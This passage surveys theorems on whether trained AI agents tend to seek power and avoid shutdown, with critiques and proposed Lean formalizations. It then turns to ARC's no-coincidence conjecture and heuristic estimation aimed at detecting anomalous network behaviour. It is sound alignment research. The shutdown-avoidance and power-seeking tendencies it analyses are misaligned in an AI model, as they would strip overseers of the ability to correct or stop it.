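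A learning algorithm's retargetability depends on its skill. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past deadly traps to find treasure. An early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for treasure could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents more inclined to seek power.

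### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the reward functions that make the agent's training behavior optimal, and assumes the agent learns one of these at random. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent may learn to value either the coin or the end of the level. Training also doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so the counting argument can rearrange those rewards freely. If the agent reaches a new situation with $n$ states that it could keep revisiting, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions it could have learned favor avoiding shutdown.

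This requires a patient agent, nonnegative rewards and a situation from which the agent can never return to any state it saw in training. Much of the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the model giving the shutdown reward only once, whereas the reward for final states in the earlier examples is repeated forever. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 0.1 on every step is worth 10 in total, compared with 1 for a single shutdown reward of 1.

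Formalizing the proof would also expose a small gap. Suppose the shutdown state and every state the agent can still reach have a reward of 0. All actions are then equally good, so an optimal agent may shut down, and swapping these rewards doesn't change its goal. The printed proof relies on a strict inequality, which becomes $0>0$ in this case. Excluding such reward functions repairs the theorem.

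### Power without a reward at every step

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree in which the agent maximizes the expected utility of the final outcome. The agent's utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible utility functions a positive probability, and gives zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally.

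One option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of lotteries over outcomes. If the larger set contains all of the smaller one and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the option with the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

Many options can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are three outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The second lets it get any one outcome with probability 3/5 and each of the other two with probability 1/5.

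| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Which option more agents prefer therefore depends on how common each kind is. Tarsney proves that this prevents any complete ranking of options by power from predicting what random agents will tend to choose. Predictions are most reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which agents with almost any goal would want.

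### Do the counts predict behavior?

What is true of most possible goals may not be true of most goals that training produces. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 favor a crime, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a criminal. Likewise, if a programmer rewards an agent for stopping at step 436 of a million, the huge number of other possible rewards doesn't necessarily make it hard for the agent to learn to stop there.

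Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but suggest it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry, but offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws. The theorems therefore give a reasonable starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but evidence about training could change that estimate a great deal.

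The counts also depend on how the modeler defines the states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the left-or-right example, there are 13 permanent states in total, and the best one is in Dreamland for 10/13 of the assignments. Before the change, 3/4 of the assignments favored going right. Dreamland is therefore an easy fix for shutdown avoidance if the theorem predicts behavior, but if a sensible agent would treat all ten states alike, counting states was the wrong method even in the original example.

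A partial answer is to count only the features that a goal could depend on. If no plausible goal depends on the differences between sheep, Dreamland is again a single state. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar for Montezuma's Revenge by letting the reward depend only on which items the player holds. But someone has to choose the features, and the right choice depends on what goals trained systems have.

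Other criticisms concern the step from these theorems to instrumental convergence. Thorstad points out that money helps with many goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. In an MDP, the reward function already includes those other values, so this criticism also depends on which goals are likely. The theorems also don't cover harm to others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. In Tarsney's example of power without such conflict, several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, so all of them have absolute power over the toppings at once. Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

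Gallow also warns that some definitions make it a tautology that power is valuable. Tarsney agrees that the simplest results are elementary, but replies that they have consequences for behavior. For example, an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some small risk to reach it.

Turner has had doubts too. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called objective maximization "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of alignment people want. A footnote in the 2022 paper says that training with a reward changes a network's behavior but doesn't necessarily make the network pursue that reward. Turner later wrote that the first paper had badly confused the two. He also came to see its focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment, though he still stands by the mathematics.

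### Statements ready for Lean

Nobody seems to have machine-checked a power-seeking theorem yet, but much of the groundwork exists. *TorchLean* (2026) defines MDPs, the equations for optimal values and a small grid world in Lean. It uses Mathlib's kernels for infinite state spaces. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) also builds on Mathlib.

The retargetability theorem is the best place to start because it needs only finite sets and permutations. The average-reward theorem also needs long-run frequencies of states, and Krakovna and Kramar's needs expected numbers of visits. Axiom Math's system leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems with 264 solved, so current provers could probably handle all three theorems.

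The statements need some care. "Favored for most goals" looks like an ordering, but it can run in a circle, just as majority votes can. Suppose three goals give options X, Y and Z the following probabilities:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

X beats Y for two of the goals, Y beats Z for two, and Z beats X for two. The relation is therefore not transitive, so a Lean author can't declare it an order.

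The word "interior" in Tarsney's theorem about sets that extend in every direction is easy to formalize incorrectly. Lotteries over three outcomes form a flat triangle in three-dimensional space, because their probabilities sum to 1. The correct interior is relative to the plane of that triangle, which contains all lists of three numbers that sum to 1. Mathlib's `interior` is relative to the whole three-dimensional space, where a flat set has no interior, so it would make the theorem vacuous. Mathlib's `intrinsicInterior` is relative to the smallest flat space that contains each set, which makes the theorem false. For example, a free choice between outcomes 1 and 2 would count as extending a coin flip between them in every direction, but an agent that values both outcomes equally gains nothing from the choice.

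### Extensions that are still open

Turner and colleagues leave open how their results for average reward carry over to discount rates close to 1. The obvious statement is false when rewards can be equal. Suppose going right in the original example leads through two rooms before the choice of final states, and one state has a reward of 0 while all others have a reward of 1. For every $\gamma$ below 1, a zero in either room favors left, a zero at $a$ favors right, and a zero anywhere else favors neither. Left is therefore favored twice as often as right, although average reward favors right. If all rewards are different, right is favored at least three times as often as left once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the rewards. A prover could look for the weakest general condition that rules out such counterexamples.

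Equal values are also a problem for results about learned policies. Turner and Tadepalli expect that if a procedure's choices converge as it runs longer, any tendency in the limit will already appear after a finite time, "under rather mild conditions" that they don't specify. Some condition is necessary, because a procedure could slightly favor the small set at every finite time and be indifferent in the limit. If no member of an orbit is indifferent in the limit, the claim is true for that orbit, because finitely many strict inequalities all hold from some time on. Finding one time that works for every orbit would require a further assumption, such as a minimum gap between the two probabilities.

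With partial observation, an agent has to act on what it has seen so far. If there are finitely many steps and possible observations, there are finitely many policies, and each policy gives a lottery over outcomes. The existing theorem about lotteries should then apply whenever the required symmetry is present, and a prover could check this now. Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply their result to partially observed problems with infinitely many states.

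The theorems still need a definition of "most" for infinite state spaces in general. An orbit can be infinite, and multiplying a countable infinity by three doesn't make it larger. Mathlib's `Set.ncard` gives every infinite set a size of 0, so a careless translation would compare 0 with 0, and the inequality would hold in both directions. One could use a probability distribution that doesn't change when states swap rewards, as Tarsney does for outcomes, but there are many such distributions and they can give different answers.

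A theorem about real trained systems would need a definition of the goal a network has learned and a distribution over the goals that training is likely to produce. Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform distribution. Replacing it with a realistic one would take experiments on trained networks as well as proofs.

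## Heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers would need to understand trained networks much better than they do now to know which goals training tends to produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, wants to predict what a network will do from its internal structure. Proving things about large networks is mostly infeasible, so ARC studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it.

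### Estimating without proving

*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector calls a network's output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows no connection between the conditions, a heuristic argument multiplies their probabilities to estimate a $10^{-18}$ chance of catastrophe. It takes about three million runs to estimate the three probabilities separately, but about $10^{18}$ runs to observe a catastrophe. The estimate could be badly wrong if the argument leaves out a connection, and it should change once someone points it out.

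Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, describe a hypothetical algorithm $G$ that takes an expression $Y$ and an argument $\pi$ and returns an estimate $G(Y\mid\pi)$. They argue that $G$ should not be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest version,

$$G\bigl(Y-G(Y\mid\pi)\mid\pi\bigr)=0 .$$

If $G$ could compute that its estimate was 5 too low, it should already have added 5. *Research update* describes another approach, based on a property called accuracy. This approach ran into obstacles even with a small set of simple arguments, so the researchers rejected it as a formalization of the principle, and the right formalization is still an open question.

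### The conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach assumes that surprising behavior has a reason that somebody could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a statement about circuits.

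A reversible circuit never sends two inputs to the same output. ARC's circuits have $3n$ wires. In its example of a random circuit, there are $n^2$ layers, and each layer assigns the wires at random to $n$ three-bit gates. Each gate is one of the $8!=40{,}320$ reversible functions on three bits. Call an input a hit if it ends in $n$ zeros and its output does too, and call a circuit hit-free if it has no hits. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program $V$, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

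- For every hit-free circuit, there is advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no such advice.

When $n=10$, the circuit has 30 wires, and $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so we expect about 1,024 hits. The probability of no hits is about $e^{-1024}$, or 1 in $10^{445}$.

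Some circuits are hit-free for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten zeros into ten ones. Others could be hit-free by luck when $n$ is small. At $n=10$, the chance of this is 1 in $10^{445}$ per circuit, but there are more than $10^{4600}$ possible circuits, so many could be lucky. But $e^{2^n}$ grows much faster than the number of circuits, and from $n=17$ on, one would not expect any lucky circuits.

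The 99% must also refer to large $n$. At $n=1$, ARC's random circuit is a single random gate, and one in 70 such gates is hit-free. $V$ has to accept all of those, so it accepts more than 1% of random circuits.

ARC's first version asked about circuits with a one-bit output that always output 1. That version failed because deep random circuits made of ordinary gates mostly compute constant functions, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. $V$ could also have ignored the advice and tested a few inputs. In the current version, at $n=100$, finding a hit by testing random inputs that end in zeros would take about $2^{100}$ attempts.

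$V$ can wrongly accept some circuits that have hits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only $2^n$ different cases then matter, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of a hit, so the circuit is hit-free with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ must accept the hit-free circuits and will probably accept the other 63% too, which is allowed because circuits of this kind are rare.

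### Why a refutation would separate NP from coNP

A property is in NP if every object that has it also has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. It is in coNP if every object that lacks it has such a certificate. Being hit-free is in coNP, because a single hit proves that a circuit isn't hit-free.

If NP equals coNP, hit-free circuits have short certificates too. The program that checks these certificates can serve as $V$. It accepts every hit-free circuit and no others, so it meets both conditions as long as at most 1% of random circuits are hit-free.

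Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, supply what is needed for that last step. They prove that random reversible circuits of moderate depth send any $k$ different inputs to nearly independent outputs, and $k=2$ is enough here. The number of hits then has a mean of about $2^n$ and a variance of at most about $2^n$. By Chebyshev's inequality,

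$$\Pr(\text{no hits})\lesssim\frac{2^n}{(2^n)^2}=2^{-n}.$$

At $n=10$ this bound is about 0.1%. It is far weaker than $e^{-1024}$ but comfortably below 1%.

The gates in this theorem act on neighboring wires. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) covers gates on randomly chosen wires, added one at a time. ARC's example applies gates in parallel layers, so a Lean author would have to adapt a proof or switch to a distribution that a theorem already covers. ARC doesn't think the choice of distribution matters much.

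Refuting the conjecture for such a distribution would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove that P ≠ NP, because a program that decides a question in polynomial time settles both the "yes" and "no" cases.

The conjecture seems much weaker than NP = coNP. To show how hard it is to recognize hit-free circuits exactly, ARC takes any circuit $D$ with an $n$-bit input and a one-bit output, and builds from it a reversible circuit on three $n$-bit strings $x$, $y$ and $z$. The reversible circuit changes nothing if $D(x)=1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$. When $z$ is all zeros, the result is a hit exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the reversible circuit is hit-free exactly when $D$ is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here, an error that a Lean proof would expose.) If the conjecture's verifier never accepted a circuit with a hit, its existence would therefore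 prove NP = coNP.

ARC's researchers believe the conjecture even though they don't believe NP = coNP. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they explain that 99% of random objects look random, so $V$ only needs to detect when a circuit doesn't look random. For example, it could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates without determining whether the circuit has hits.

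### What a prover could settle

With definitions of reversible circuits and running time in place, the conjecture is short in Lean:

```lean
def HitFree {n : ℕ} (C : RevCircuit n) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, EndsInZeros n x → ¬ EndsInZeros n (C.run x)

def Accepted (V : Verifier) (p : Polynomial ℕ) {n : ℕ}
    (C : RevCircuit n) : Prop :=
  ∃ advice : List Bool,
    advice.length ≤ p.eval C.size ∧ V.accepts C advice

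def NoCoincidence : Prop :=
  ∃ (V : Verifier) (p : Polynomial ℕ), V.PolyTime ∧
    (∀ n (C : RevCircuit n), HitFree C → Accepted V p C) ∧
    ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, randomCircuit n {C | Accepted V p C} ≤ 1 / 100
```

A prover could show that the conjecture follows from NP = coNP. It could also formalize a version about triangles in graphs, which ARC considered before the version about circuits. In a graph with three groups of 10,000 vertices, where each pair from different groups is joined with probability 1/100, the expected number of triangles is about a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC's theorem gives a verifier that recognizes such graphs given short advice. The verifier must run in time proportional to the number of edges, because with more time it could count the triangles.

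The conjecture is hard to prove or disprove. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that are hit-free purely by luck. Researchers might still find a particular $V$ that seems to work.

One commenter pointed out a difficulty with refuting the conjecture by explicit counterexample. If someone proves that every circuit in an infinite family is hit-free, that proof can serve as the advice for each circuit. A refutation would therefore have to show that every $V$ fails on some circuit without exhibiting a family that comes with such a proof.

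A conditional refutation is more realistic. Suppose there are hit-free circuits that no polynomial-time test, even one with advice, accepts noticeably more often than random circuits. The conjecture requires $V$ to be a test that does, so the conjecture would be false. Standard cryptographic assumptions usually concern tests without advice, so they don't immediately imply that such circuits exist. A prover could look for a natural assumption that does.

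The complexity results of autumn 2026 don't settle the question. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) proved in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that a deterministic program can simulate $t$ steps of any nondeterministic machine in $2^{o(t)}$ steps. This speeds up the search for certificates but doesn't show that hit-free circuits have short ones. It doesn't speed up the search for hits in ARC's example either, because running the circuit on a guessed input takes at least $n^3$ steps, one per gate, and the resulting bound is far worse than trying all $2^{2n}$ inputs.

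Methods for proving P ≠ NP are still far away. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has proved that any function in NP needs circuits of more than linear size. On November 24, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. This result doesn't separate NP from coNP. Varun Kanade of Oxford says in Zhang Jiaxin's Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) that P versus NP still needs new methods.

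### Shrinking the 1%

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* tries to reduce the share of circuits that $V$ wrongly accepts. Deciding whether $V$ wrongly accepts a circuit is an NP problem, because a hit and the accepted advice together certify that it does. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so some translation $f$ turns every wrongly accepted circuit into one with a hit and every other circuit into one without.

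The new verifier accepts $C$ only if its advice makes $V$ accept both $C$ and $f(C)$. If $C$ is hit-free, then so is $f(C)$, and suitable advice exists for both. If $V$ wrongly accepts $C$, then $f(C)$ has a hit, so $V$ may still reject $f(C)$.

The argument assumes that each round catches at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the remaining mistakes. After $m$ rounds, at most $0.01(1-\delta)^m$ of circuits with hits are then wrongly accepted. With $\delta=0.1$, this bound falls below one in a million after 88 rounds. However, if each translation squares the circuit's size, the running time could be a polynomial of degree around $2^{88}$.

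An ARC researcher who commented saw no clear reason why the assumption should hold. With a stronger assumption and efficient translations, the method would remove every mistake, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Another ARC researcher doubted that this equivalence has an easy proof. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

### Random neural networks

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) replaces the circuits with random neural networks. The coincidence is now that no input in a given set produces an output whose coordinates are all negative. This is surprising only if the network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent, which depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies.

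They find that outputs become nearly independent in deep, wide networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard Gaussian inputs. The popular ReLU function, $\max(z,0)$, averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. Subtracting this average from ReLU makes the new average zero, and small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer.

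Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the resulting conjecture is true. Their proof ignores some small terms in an expansion from physics, and a Lean version would have to bound them. The part about how correlations change from layer to layer is ordinary analysis, and a prover could start there.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has focused on the matching sampling principle, a more practical claim that whatever one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well from its structure. In the first version, an estimator received the network's parameters $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ about as long as $\theta$. That version was trivial because $\pi$ could contain the answer.

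The revised version gives the network $M_\theta$ a second input $c$, called the context. The estimator $G$ must now answer a different question for each $c$, and $\pi$ is too short to list all the answers. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, $G$ must take no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

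The right-hand side is the error one would expect from sampling. $G$ must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not defined. Roughly, it means that $G$ can't rely on unchecked inputs resembling checked ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the 100 inputs checked, out of $2^n$ possible inputs, all give 1. Sampling would estimate 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation should return $100/2^n$. Without this undefined requirement, sampling itself would satisfy the principle.

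Another version requires that an algorithm can find the explanation by monitoring training, in about the time training takes. The version in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* covers only random networks and other random instances, which need no explanation.

ARC has proved one such case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and $n$ neurons per layer. Its algorithm starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. For more precision, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values are from a Gaussian distribution.

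Sampling takes about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm needs about as many operations, and that an improved one needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/n$. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the algorithms were sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling.

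The second theorem is better to state in Lean, because ordinary sampling would prove the first if an author let its estimator use randomness.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods for three other random problems. The methods roughly match sampling when estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap and when counting solutions to random logical formulas, but they do worse than sampling on permanents of random matrices.

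### Objections to the agenda

Some critics doubt that every outrageous coincidence has a short reason. One commenter cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, by which some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and argued that heuristic systems would have similar limits. ARC's researchers replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that they expect reasons only for coincidences so unlikely that none of the available candidates should show one by luck. They also sampled small hit-free circuits at random and found an obvious reason in each case. This is encouraging but weak evidence about large circuits.

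*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out a weakness in measuring success by squared error. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, guessing zero has a squared error of $10^{-12}$, while an estimate from 1,000 samples has an expected squared error of about $10^{-9}$. So an estimator can beat sampling by this measure and still be useless for rare events. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure, but the proved results don't cover them.

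Finding explanations may be harder than showing that they exist. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished network would not uncover it, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined this and other difficulties in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The series also includes a case for optimism, which is that networks learned through training when to memorize separate facts, such as that apples fall and that pears fall, and when to find a common theory, though someone could once have objected that they never would.

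*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial case in which an estimator needs an explanation, and its author would regard continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag." Nobody has yet stated an exact conjecture for mechanistic anomaly detection, the plan to notice when a network performs well for the wrong reasons.

| Claim | Status | What a Lean version needs |
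|---|---|---|
| NP = coNP implies the no-coincidence conjecture | Provable from paper theorems | Near-independence for pairs of inputs |
| No-coincidence theorem for triangles | Paper theorem | Random graphs and linear running time |
| Faster estimates for wide random networks | Paper theorem | Cumulants and a way to count operations |
| Reducing the 1% | Paper theorem under an unproved assumption | Translations between NP problems |
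| Near-independence in wide networks | Paper theorem with informal steps | Bounds on the ignored terms |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Exact open problem | A fixed distribution of circuits |
| Neural-network version | Exact open problem once its parameters are fixed | Network sizes, precision and a set of inputs |
| Matching sampling principle | Definition-dependent | A definition of "mechanistic" |
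| Estimators can't predict their own errors | Definition-dependent | A condition that good estimators can meet |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Not yet a conjecture | A definition of "the wrong reasons" |
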